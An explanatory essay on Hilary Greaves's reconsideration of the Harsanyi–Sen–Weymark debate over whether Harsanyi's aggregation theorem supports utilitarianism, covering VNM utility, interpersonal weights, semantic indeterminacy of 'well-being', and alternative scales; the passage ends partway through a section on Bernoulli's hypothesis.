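# Greaves on whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism

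## What did Harsanyi prove, and why do Sen and Weymark deny that it is utilitarianism?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem, which concerns how the overall goodness of a state of affairs depends on how well things go for each person. He took it to support utilitarianism, the view that one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. Two other economists, Amartya Sen and John Weymark, replied that the quantities Harsanyi's theorem adds up need not be quantities of well-being, and theirs appears to be the dominant view. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves sides with Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning that his sum could fail to match.

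Textbook utilitarianism has three parts: a theory of well-being (pleasure, for the classical utilitarians), a rule for getting from individual well-being to overall good (add it up), and a theory of right action (do whatever brings about the most good). The classical writers gave almost no argument for adding. Jeremy Bentham told readers to "sum up the numbers" for everyone an act affects and take the balance, but Greaves points out that he never tried to justify summing in particular. John Stuart Mill argued only that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the general happiness is "a good to the aggregate of all persons", which is not clearly a claim about sums.

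The omission matters because there are other ways to combine people's well-being. Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being counts for more the worse off its recipient is. They also add across people, but only after applying a function to each person's well-being that flattens out as well-being rises. Harsanyi thought the theory of choice under risk gave a reason to prefer the plain sum.

### Utilities from gambles

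John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed that theory in the 1940s. It deals with lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how a ranking of lotteries yields numbers. Suppose that for some person a banana is the best outcome, a coconut is the worst, and a strawberry is somewhere between. The banana gets 1 and the coconut gets 0. If a strawberry for certain is as good as a 50–50 chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry gets 0.5. If it is only as good as a one-in-ten chance of a banana (and a coconut otherwise), it gets 0.1.

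The procedure works when the ranking obeys four conditions, the expected utility axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both does not change which is better.
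- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Given these, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Numbers that rank lotteries in this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, written u.

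The choice of banana and coconut as endpoints was arbitrary. Choosing other endpoints replaces every utility u with au + b, where a is positive, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This changes the unit and the zero point but preserves ratios of differences. If the step from coconut to strawberry is twice the step from strawberry to banana on one such scale, it is twice as large on all of them. A scale is cardinal if these ratios are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 are equivalent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown how to derive a cardinal scale from a ranking, provided that the ranking covers lotteries as well as outcomes.

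### The Aggregation Theorem

Harsanyi applied this machinery twice over, to the individual and to the whole. In Greaves's version there is a fixed population and, for each person, a ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person. There is also one ranking of the same lotteries as better or worse overall. (Harsanyi himself spoke of preferences. The two readings coincide if well-being consists in getting what one prefers.) The theorem has three premises:

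1. The overall ranking obeys the expected utility axioms.
2. Each person's ranking obeys them as well.
3. A lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

It follows that we can choose a VNM utility function for each person, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, so that the overall ranking is by the expected value of u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

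Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show how a sum follows from premises that don't include addition. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann is also fond of apples, and Bob of strawberries. An apple has utility a on Ann's own scale, and a strawberry has utility s on Bob's. On the overall scale, giving each of them a banana has value 1 and giving each a coconut has value 0. The task is to find x, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

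A coin toss could distribute the fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By ex ante Pareto, the two coin tosses are therefore equally good overall.

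The first toss is worth ½x, since its other half is worth nothing. The second is worth half of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Now hold Bob at his coconut. Only Ann's fortunes vary, so by ex ante Pareto the overall ranking must follow hers, and an apple for her is worth the fraction a of whatever a banana for her is worth overall. Call that last quantity p. Then "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is worth pa. By the same reasoning "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is worth qs, where q is the overall value of a banana for Bob while Ann has a coconut. So ½x = ½(pa + qs), and hence

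x = pa + qs.

With a at 0.8, s at 0.5, and p and q both at one half, the outcome is worth 0.65. The weights p and q can disappear from view, because the unit of each person's scale is free: multiply Ann's utilities by p and Bob's by q, and the overall value is a plain sum. The plus sign comes from the arithmetic of probability. Ex ante Pareto lets one trade a situation in which Ann and Bob both receive something for a gamble on which of them receives it, and gambles add. (The construction assumes that anyone's fruit can go with anyone else's. Later proofs manage without this, at the price of some linear algebra.)

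Harsanyi had reached a similar formula with a different argument in 1953. In his Impartial Observer Theorem, moral judgements are the preferences of someone who has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's tastes. If this observer obeys the expected utility axioms, and follows each person's own ranking when imagining being that person, the observer will rank social states by the average of everyone's VNM utilities. The objections that follow also apply to this theorem, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) remark in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, but they are easier to see in the other theorem.

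Some critics reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Peter Diamond attacked independence in 1967, arguing that an ethical assessment may depend on whether the procedure for distributing things is fair, as well as on what people end up with. Others reject ex ante Pareto because anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer the first coin toss to the second, which guarantees that one person does well while the other gets a coconut. Sen shares Diamond's doubt, but in the objection for which he and Weymark are known, they grant Harsanyi all three premises.

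### Is VNM utility well-being?

Suppose, then, that overall good is a sum of VNM utilities, u. Utilitarians hold that it is a sum of well-being, w. For each person, u and w must at least agree on order, because u comes from a ranking of what is better for that person. But the argument also needs u and w to be cardinally equivalent, which means that for each person taken separately they agree on all ratios of differences. Sen and Weymark object that Harsanyi has not shown this.

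In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen denies that Harsanyi's theorem establishes utilitarianism. He calls VNM utilities "V-values" and concedes that social welfare, measured in V-values, is a linear combination of individual V-values. But he argues that people who say social welfare is not a linear function of individual welfare may be talking about something else, and "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only".

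He makes the point with an imaginary conversation about two people and two social states. One speaker judges the better-off person's welfare to be 10 in state y and 5 in state x, and the worse-off person's to be 0 in y and 2 in x. Total welfare is therefore 10 in y and 7 in x. The speaker still recommends x, because it treats the worse-off person better, and obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in doing so. On the same scale from 0 to 10, the speaker's V-values are 10 and 0 for the two people in y, and 7 and 4 in x. These sum to 10 for y and 11 for x. The theorem holds, since the speaker maximises a sum of V-values. But the V-values already reflect the speaker's concern for the worse off, and the speaker is not a utilitarian about welfare. Sen objects that one cannot settle a serious moral question by defining utilities so that their only use is to be added.

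Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, made the criticism more formal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries, and a ranking contains only order. Cubing every lottery's expected utility leaves the order unchanged, so the cubes represent the ranking just as faithfully. They lack only the convenient property that a lottery's number equals the expected value of its outcomes' numbers. If one measures each person's good by the cubes, overall good becomes the sum of the cube roots of people's numbers. Weymark concluded that the linearity of the formula for overall good has no significance, since the formula is linear only if one chooses VNM utilities, and "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

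Mongin and Pivato consider someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. On a VNM scale, this means ½u(1000) + ½u(0) > u(500), which rearranges to u(1000) − u(500) > u(500) − u(0). The second inequality still records only how the person ranks the gamble against the sure $500. It doesn't show that the second $500 matters more to them than the first, though it is easy to read it that way.

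Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish Weymark's objection from Sen's. Weymark argues that the axioms alone give no reason to prefer u to any increasing transform of it. Sen argues that even if u is a good cardinal scale for predicting choices under risk, well-being may have a different scale. Sen later wrote that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare turns out to be the sum.

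An answer to Weymark would thus not automatically answer Sen. The philosopher John Broome tried to answer Weymark. He observed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theory contains both a ranking and an operation that mixes two lotteries into a third, and he argued that this operation makes the theory cardinal. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that he and Sen had overlooked the operation, but argued that their criticism still applies to the theory with this operation included.

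To see how much the gap could matter, suppose that well-being has its own cardinal scale, the same for everyone, and that each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, u = √w. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this function to compare two outcomes for two people. In the first, both have 5 units of well-being. In the second, one has 10 and the other has none.

| Outcome | Total well-being | Total VNM utility |
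|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between (10, 0) and (5, 5), because total well-being is the same in both. Ranking by the sum of utilities places (5, 5) well above (10, 0), and places (10, 0) level with (2.5, 2.5), which has half the total well-being. This ranking is prioritarian about well-being, w, and satisfies every premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

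The same square-root function applies to gambles. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of ½ × √10, or about 1.58, so it is worth as much to the person who faces it as 2.5 units of well-being for certain, although its expected well-being is 5. The figure is 2.5 in both cases because, under Harsanyi's premises, the same curve describes the proper attitude to risk in a person's well-being and, given that everyone has the same utility function, the proper attitude to inequality between people. If the curve is a straight line, there is no caution about risk and no priority for the worse off, and utilitarianism is true. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rightly count this link as a significant result in itself. But deriving utilitarianism from it requires a further premise, such as Bernoulli's hypothesis that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected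 well-being is at least as great.

The objection shows only that u might not measure well-being. Mongin and Pivato complain that the most vehement critics go from this to claiming that it does not, which would require a separate argument. Harsanyi failed to rule out the square root, but no one in this exchange has shown that it is correct.

### The problem of weights

A different objection would remain even if everyone agreed that u and w are cardinally equivalent. VNM utilities don't support interpersonal comparisons, which compare one person's gain or loss in well-being with another's. Ann's utilities come from a ranking that concerns only Ann, and Bob's from a ranking that concerns only Bob. Giving each of them a 1 for a banana was a convention, so it doesn't show whether a banana does as much for Ann as it does for Bob.

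Greaves's formula shows no weights only because the choice of units absorbs p and q. If well-being is instead measured on a scale that is comparable between people, the conclusion is that overall good is given by a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, where the a's are positive but may differ. This is weighted utilitarianism, which allows Ann a weight of 3 and Bob a weight of 1, so that one unit of well-being for Ann counts for more than two for Bob. No classical utilitarian held such a view. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make the weights equal, but as Mongin and Pivato note, nothing in the theorem justifies that choice. Greaves calls the criticism "well taken" and accepts that Harsanyi has established weighted utilitarianism at most, but sets the matter aside to concentrate on whether u measures well-being.

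She can afford to, since the repair is fairly cheap if well-being is comparable between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which swapping people's levels of well-being among them makes an outcome neither better nor worse. So Ann at level 3 with Bob at level 7 is as good as Ann at 7 with Bob at 3. In utilities,

u_Ann(3) + u_Bob(7) = u_Ann(7) + u_Bob(3),

and therefore u_Bob(7) − u_Bob(3) = u_Ann(7) − u_Ann(3). The same holds for any other pair of levels, so a rise from one level to another adds the same amount to the total whoever enjoys it. D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008), proved a result of this kind with a condition that they call Anonymity: with it the weights are equal, and without it they are merely positive. The addition does go beyond Harsanyi's own framework, which holds a single set of utility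 functions fixed. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, pointed out that a symmetry requirement cannot, strictly speaking, even be stated there, because it concerns what happens when utility levels change hands.

Impartiality does not answer Sen's objection, however. If everyone's utility is √w, then (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, as impartiality requires, but both still rank below (5, 5).

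## How does Greaves answer the objection?

Harsanyi replied to Sen several times, but the two talked past each other on this point. In 1975 Harsanyi criticised what he took to be Sen's theory, on which social welfare depends on both the average and the inequality of people's utilities. Sen called the theory "a figment of Harsanyi's imagination". He wrote that it would be "grotesque" to propose a non-linear function of VNM utilities, and that he had never done so. Sen had been talking about welfare, which Harsanyi seems to have read only as another name for VNM utility.

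In a 1977 reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi used Sen's concession that social welfare is linear in VNM utilities against him. Harsanyi argued that Sen would have us act as good utilitarians while refusing to call VNM utility a measure of anyone's welfare. He could not see what we would gain from this "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The complaint has some merit. In the square-root example, Harsanyi and a critic who accepts the square root both rank (5, 5) above (10, 0), but they disagree about whether to call that ranking utilitarian or prioritarian.

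Sen's imaginary conversation of 1976 already contained a similar exchange. The speaker representing Harsanyi objects that he can't relate the other speaker's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The other speaker agrees, but replies that he can't relate Harsanyi's numbers to behaviour either, since they concern hypothetical choices between being one person and being another. He says his own numbers "reflect my introspection on the subject as do yours, I presume".

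### Must a concept come with a measuring procedure?

Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she thinks he may have had a principled reason for missing it. She tentatively suggests that he missed it because he and Sen held different theories of what gives a concept its content.

Operationalists hold that a concept has definite content only if some measuring procedure determines when it applies. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, for example, asked for "a definition based on a criterion that allows us to measure it". In the early twentieth century, this view made people suspicious of assigning numbers to mental states. They accepted orderings, because one can observe which of two things a person chooses. They were much more doubtful of claims that one gain is twice as large as another, until von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such ratios from choices between gambles.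 An operationalist would conclude that cardinal claims about well-being must be about VNM utility, because no other cardinal notion has a measurement behind it, and so would not understand what Sen was asking.

Greaves calls the opposite view "primitivism". On this view, a concept can be basic, and if we can tell by intuition when it applies, it needs no further justification. She counts Sen as a primitivist because he appeals to introspection. The label doesn't fit him perfectly. Her quotation from the dialogue omits a line in which Sen's speaker says of the welfare numbers, "I can axiomatize them in many different ways", with a note citing a standard treatise on measurement. The speaker is claiming to have more than intuition, although Sen doesn't state the axioms.

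Greaves rejects both theories. Operationalism rules out too much. Newtonian mechanics gives no way to measure force alone or mass alone, because any attempt to define mass by measurement already relies on the notion of force or of an inertial frame. Yet "force" and "mass" are model examples of meaningful scientific terms. An operationalist might propose testing the theory's terms all together instead, but this would explain only how new theoretical words get their meaning from observational words we already understand. It would not explain how the observational words get their meaning.

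Primitivism rules out too little. Greaves imagines someone who is intensely curious about whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before. Even if this person insists that the question must have an answer, and claims to detect it by introspection, we should conclude that there is no real question. "Well-being" is obviously less empty than "blorg", but Greaves suggests that it might have had enough content for us to say which of two lives is better for a person, yet too little for Sen's question to have an answer.

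### Words with several exact meanings

A word is semantically indeterminate when the way people use it leaves open which of several precise things it refers to. Greaves's closest parallel to well-being is the size of a cube. A team has to store cubic packages in a room with doorways of various sizes, and one member asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. If "twice as big" means twice the side length, it does. If it means twice the face area, the doorway need be only about 1.41 times as wide, and if it means twice the volume, about 1.26 times. The way people talk about size doesn't settle which meaning is right, so the question has no correct answer until someone makes it more precise.

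All three measures agree on which of two cubes is bigger, but they disagree about ratios of differences. If three cubes have sides of 1, 2 and 3 metres, the two steps from smallest to largest are equal when measured by side, but they are 7 and 19 cubic metres when measured by volume. Sen and Weymark say that u and w might likewise agree on order but disagree about ratios of differences.

Her other main example comes from physics. In Newton's theory, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving. In special relativity, no quantity fits both descriptions. Momentum is rest mass times velocity times a factor that is close to 1 at everyday speeds and reaches 1.25 at 60 per cent of the speed of light. Rest mass doesn't depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Multiplying velocity by relativistic mass, which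 is rest mass times that factor, gives the right momentum, but relativistic mass increases with speed. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about whether Newtonians were referring to rest mass or relativistic mass.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, with an older example. Before Newton, people applied "heavier than" almost entirely to objects near the Earth's surface, where mass and weight go together, so their usage could hardly settle whether the phrase meant "having more mass than" or "having more weight than". We can still say that they spoke truly when they called one object heavier than another that had both less mass and less weight. But if an object on the Moon has more mass and less weight than one on Earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in their sense. Nobody could have noticed this gap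 until a better theory distinguished mass from weight.

Greaves needs a definition of truth that allows for words that lack exact meanings. She calls an assignment of exact meanings to words an admissible interpretation if it respects what the words already mean and the systematic connections between them. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Kit Fine argued in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that some sentences are neither. Making a sentence more precise should preserve its truth-value, so a vague sentence that we could sharpen into either a truth or a falsehood cannot have been true or false to begin with.

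By this standard, "mass does not depend on speed" was neither true nor false when a Newtonian said it, and the same goes for "momentum is mass times velocity". The conjunction of the two was false, because one or the other is false on every exact meaning of "mass". "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" was true. This theory is called supervaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the objection that a sentence is not true before anyone makes it exact just because it would be true however they did so. Greaves's argument depends mainly on some sentences being neither true nor false, which this objection does not dispute.

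In the square-root example, suppose that usage leaves it indeterminate whether "well-being" refers to w or u. Then "(5, 5) and (10, 0) contain equal total well-being" is neither true nor false, since the totals are equal in w and unequal in u. But "(5, 5) is better overall" is true, because the overall ranking is the same whichever quantity we call well-being.

### What did "well-being" mean before the 1940s?

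Greaves asks what utilitarians were referring to when they talked about well-being before decision theory existed. She grants that every candidate meaning gives the same ranking of which lives are better for a person. Her three main hypotheses also assume that well-being can be compared between people, but they differ on whether its scale matches that of VNM utility. The table gives her verdict on each hypothesis, and on a fourth possibility, assuming Harsanyi's premises are correct.

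| What "well-being" referred to | Weighted utilitarianism as originally meant | What Harsanyi achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity cardinally equivalent to VNM utility | True | He proved it |
| A quantity with the same order as VNM utility, but not cardinally equivalent to it | False | He disproved it |
| Nothing definite: the word was indeterminate between quantities of both kinds | Neither true nor false | He proved it on one precisification |
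| An ordering and nothing more | Makes no definite claim | He gave the word a new meaning |

Sen and Weymark complained only that Harsanyi had left something unproved. The word "disproved" is stronger because, if well-being is not cardinally equivalent to VNM utility, his theorem counts against utilitarianism. In the square-root example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each exactly as good overall as (2.5, 2.5). A weighted sum of well-being, with weight a for Ann and b for Bob, would have to match both comparisons. The first requires 10a = 2.5a + 2.5b, so b must be three times a. The second requires 10b = 2.5a + 2.5b, so a must be three times b. No positive weights satisfy both.

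If the word "well-being" was indeterminate, the theorem still establishes, on every reading of it, that overall good is a sum of increasing functions, one for each person's well-being. On Greaves's account, the word's old meaning was too imprecise to settle whether those functions are linear.

The hypothesis that "well-being" was merely ordinal is easy to confuse with the hypothesis that it was indeterminate. If the word definitely referred to an ordering, it gave no meaning to the question of how much better one life is than another. If it was indeterminate, there were several suitable quantities and no fact about which was meant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested something between the two when they compared utility to temperature, which people could only rank as hotter or colder until thermometry gave it a more informative scale. Broome also doubted that we have "a clear intuitive concept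 of good that is quantitative". Greaves conjectures that they would be happy to accept indeterminacy as a friendly amendment. The difference between ordinality and indeterminacy matters for Harsanyi because attaching a cardinal scale to a word that definitely meant an ordering would revise its use. Greaves thinks the ordinal hypothesis is unlikely because people already compared the sizes of gains in well-being.

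### When may one stipulate?

Nobody objects to a physics textbook that defines "mass" as rest mass, although other textbooks have defined it as relativistic mass. If their authors were reporting what Newtonians meant by the word, they would be contradicting one another. Greaves reads them as stipulating how to use the word from now on. Such a stipulation becomes true if enough people adopt it, and her only complaint is that the authors did not all choose the same definition. Vargas (2022), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that physicists since then seem largely to have settled on rest mass.

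Greaves accepts a stipulation as a precisification only if the new usage rules out some of the old admissible interpretations and adds none. Sentences that were true under the old usage then stay true, false ones stay false, and only sentences that were neither can change. A stipulation that fails this test changes the subject, as it would if we defined "the eradication of poverty" as having a particle accelerator that runs at 14 TeV and then announced that we had eradicated poverty.

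Some philosophers are stricter about stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. A speaker could stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but according to the entry this would only change the topic to something that sounds like decapitation. The stipulation doesn't change how the word applies to ordinary beheadings, so it seems to pass Greaves's test. She would presumably reply that we don't need an answer about the two-headed man. She excludes baldness for a similar reason. On her view, stipulation is the right response when a better theory needs a distinction that the older theory didn't draw, as relativity does with "mass" and decision theory does with "well-being".

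If the word "well-being" was indeterminate, Harsanyi could not truthfully have said that the nineteenth-century utilitarians were right, or that they were wrong. Nor should he have dropped the subject, because he would have missed the discovery that their claim is true on one exact reading. Greaves thinks he should have begun by admitting that "Is utilitarianism true?" was a badly formulated question. He could then have stipulated that "well-being" would refer to a quantity cardinally equivalent to VNM utility, and presented his theorems as an argument that weighted utilitarianism, so understood, is true. She faults him for not explaining that he was stipulating, and perhaps also for not noting that the stipulation respects earlier usage only if the word really was indeterminate. Apart from these omissions, she writes, "he can only be thanked".

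Sen had complained that an axiomatic argument for utilitarianism would have more content if its premises were further from its conclusion. Harsanyi's definition of well-being assumes less of the conclusion than this suggests. It fixes a scale for each person's well-being but leaves open how to combine different people's well-being. Adding them up still requires the premises about the overall ranking that Diamond and others dispute, so the conclusion could be false even if we accept Harsanyi's definition.

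Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the theorem differently. They assume a social observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of utilities that Bentham, Jevons and Edgeworth had in mind, and they hold that only an independent benchmark of this sort can show whether the theorem bears on utilitarianism. Greaves replies that this benchmark was not a sum of any definite quantity. One can add a symbol for "true well-being" to the formal theory, but until someone says what it refers to, it is "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that the classical utilitarians were unconcerned with risk, which they take to be why the benchmark must be independent of VNM utility. For Greaves, this lack of concern could equally help to explain why the classical utilitarians never specified what they were summing, much as people never specified what "heavier than" meant while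 they stayed near the surface of the Earth.

Epistemicism, a minority view, holds that apparently indeterminate words have exact meanings that we cannot discover, so there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Field finds this "beyond belief", and thinks it blurs an important distinction between facts we can't verify and questions that have no factual answer. Lorentz and Einstein, for example, agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Greaves conjectures that epistemicism would change only the formulation of her argument. It might do more than that, because if "well-being" in fact referred to something other than VNM utility, Harsanyi's stipulation did change the subject, even though nobody could have known it.

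### Two claims of different strength

Greaves defends two claims. The bolder one is that the dispute is only semantic, "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks the open question is which quantity the word "well-being" refers to, whereas Sen and Weymark write as if everyone already knew that and the question were whether the quantity matches VNM utility. She makes this claim firmly, and invites readers with no interest in "mere" semantics to skip her attempt to work out which quantity the word refers to.

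Greaves's other claim, which she makes tentatively, is that "well-being" was indeterminate and so referred to no single quantity. She says only that this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the term referred determinately to something cardinally equivalent to VNM utility are both more plausible than the one that would make Sen and Weymark right.

The two claims are less independent than this division suggests. In her conclusion, Greaves concedes that the critics would be correct if "well-being" definitely referred to a scale other than VNM utility, such as a count of the steps between one degree of happiness and another. Whether such a count matches VNM utility would then be a substantive question, though in her view not an enormously important one. So the dispute is purely verbal only if "well-being" did not already refer to such a scale.

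## Does her answer succeed?

Sen's side needs more than the mere possibility of other scales to show that "well-being" already referred to a scale of its own. Squaring VNM utility gives another scale, but one still defined through gambles, and it isn't definite until someone fixes a zero point. Adding 1 to all of a person's utilities doesn't change how they rank lotteries, but it turns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 2 and 3. Their squares change from 0, 1 and 4 to 1, 4 and 9, so the ratio of the two steps between squares changes from 1:3 to 3:5. A serious rival would be a scale that one can describe without mentioning lotteries.

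### Scales that do not rely on gambles

Greaves knew of three attempts to describe such a scale, only one of which anyone had defended in print. These are the first three entries in the table. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss close relatives of all three and add the table's other entries.

| Method | How it measures well-being | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Counting degrees of happiness | Group together all brain states in which a person is equally happy, put the groups in order, and count the steps between them | Well-being is happiness, and only finitely many groups lie between any two |
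| Measuring the brain | Use the scale of whatever happiness depends on, such as a hormone level or the firing rate of some neurons | Well-being is happiness, and the same bodily change always makes the same difference to it |
| Separable dimensions | Find scores for health, education, housing and so on whose total ranks lives correctly | Each dimension contributes independently of the others |
| Trade-offs between persons | If raising four people from neutral to x is as good as raising one person from neutral to the top, x is worth a quarter of the top | Overall good is a sum of well-being |
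| Trade-offs over time | If four years at x are as good as one year at the top, x is worth a quarter of the top | A life's well-being is the sum of the well-being in its years |
| Ranking exchanges | If going from neutral to x is as good for someone as going from x to the top, x is halfway | People's gains can be ranked consistently by size |

Most of these assumptions are at least as contentious as Harsanyi's. Trade-offs between persons can't help test his conclusion, because they presuppose it. Trade-offs over time exclude the view that extra years add less and less as a life gets longer. Greaves concedes that separability isn't plausible for dimensions like health and education.

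The ranking of exchanges is harder to dismiss. It is not among Greaves's three methods, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the most general method because it places no substantive constraints on comparisons of well-being. It could easily produce a different scale from the one based on gambles. In the earlier fruit example, an apple had a utility of 0.8 for Ann. If swapping a coconut for an apple is as good for her as swapping an apple for a banana, the apple is at 0.5 on the exchange scale, so u and w are not cardinally equivalent.

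Greaves herself relies on comparisons of this kind. To show that "well-being" meant more than an ordering, she cites the platitude that a hundred dollars improves your life more if you are on the breadline than if you are comfortably off. That is a ranking of two exchanges, and it involves no chance.

She could reply that such platitudes are too coarse to determine a scale. If each extra dollar adds less to w than the one before, the same is true of √w, so the platitude about the hundred dollars holds on both scales. To choose between them, people would have to agree on finer comparisons, such as whether one gain is exactly as large as another, and there is little sign that ordinary talk about well-being has settled these. The method of exchanges shows what a scale independent of gambles would consist in, but not that the facts needed to determine one exist.

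### Which scale fits the word?

Greaves uses a common philosophical account of how words get their meanings to try to settle what "well-being" referred to. The account has two main principles, charity and naturalness. Charity favours interpretations that make most of what people say true, or at least reasonable for them to believe. Naturalness favours properties that aren't gerrymandered. Without naturalness, charity would be too easy to satisfy. For example, if Greaves mistakenly said that her yellow front door was blue, we could make her statement true by letting "blue" refer to all the blue things plus that door.

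She argues that charity favours VNM utility over any physical scale. VNM utility comes from judgements about which gambles are better, so it must have some connection with how much a change matters. A count of degrees of happiness need not have any, because there might be many more degrees between two states near the top of the scale than between two near the bottom, even though people would ordinarily judge the two gains about equal.

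Naturalness helps Greaves less. On the best-developed account, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in the vocabulary of basic physics, so a firing rate would be far more natural than anything derived from gambles. Greaves calls this account "wildly implausible", but admits that nobody has properly worked out an alternative. She therefore treats naturalness as either roughly neutral or favourable to a physical scale.

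This is a good argument against the physical scales, but a weaker one for VNM utility. Exchanges are as closely connected with what matters as gambles are, so charity gives no reason to favour gambles over exchanges. The argument even depends on exchanges, since its objection to the count of degrees is that it doesn't match people's judgements about which gains are equal. If those judgements can count against a physical scale, they could in principle count against VNM utility too.

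Some also dispute that gambles reveal only how much a change matters. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that a person's attitude to financial risk depends partly on how much they value extra money and partly on their attitude to "pure risk", and that these two influences are independent. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, likewise treats VNM utility as a hybrid of welfare and the person's attitude to risk in welfare. He derives a different measure of welfare from what he calls natural working hypotheses. This measure still rests on purely ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their reports of which situations are better for them. With this measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

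Dietrich's result is awkward for anyone who thinks that VNM utility is the only measure of well-being with a definite construction. Greaves could accept Dietrich's construction and treat the working hypotheses as another way to make an inexact word exact. But then the word would have two worked-out exact meanings, and utilitarianism would be true under one and false under the other.

### Could a prioritarian stipulate too?

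If "well-being" was indeterminate between u and w, Harsanyi may define it as u. But by Greaves's test, a prioritarian may equally define it as w, since this also rules out some of the old interpretations without adding new ones. The physics textbooks' two definitions of "mass" were likewise both permissible. If "well-being" is defined as w, the theorem would show that weighted utilitarianism is false. Greaves's argument shows that Harsanyi's definition doesn't change the subject, but it gives no reason to prefer that definition to the prioritarian's.

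His definition may still be more useful. Anyone who accepts the expected utility axioms for individuals already has u, whereas prioritarians have to say what w is. To give extra weight to the worse off, they must know when a gain to a badly off person is the same size as a gain to a well-off one. If there is no fact about when two such gains are equal, it is unclear what giving extra weight means.

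Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this the "content problem". She reports that prioritarians have increasingly responded to it by giving up the supposedly primitive quantity of well-being, w, and stating their view in terms of VNM utility, u. She argues that this produces a different theory. "Primitivist" prioritarianism gives priority to those who are worse off as measured by w, and "Technical" prioritarianism to those who are worse off as measured by u. In her view, the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support the Technical version.

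A Primitivist can accept all three of Harsanyi's premises, as the square-root example shows, and may disagree with him only about what to call well-being. A Technical prioritarian has to reject a premise, and so disagrees with him however the word "well-being" is used. Suppose that overall good is the expected total of √u, and that the choice affects only one person. An even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 is better for that person than a utility of 4 for certain, because its expected utility is 5. But the expected value of √u is about 1.58 for the gamble and 2 for the sure thing, so the sure thing is better overall, contrary to ex ante Pareto.

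### Arguing for Bernoulli's hypothesis

One could also defend Harsanyi by granting that well-being has its own scale and arguing that this scale matches VNM utility. The two would match if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true, that is, if one lottery were better for a person than another exactly when it gave her higher expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that even Broome, who has done most to develop this defence, finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It implies that keeping a moderately good life is no better for you than an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it.

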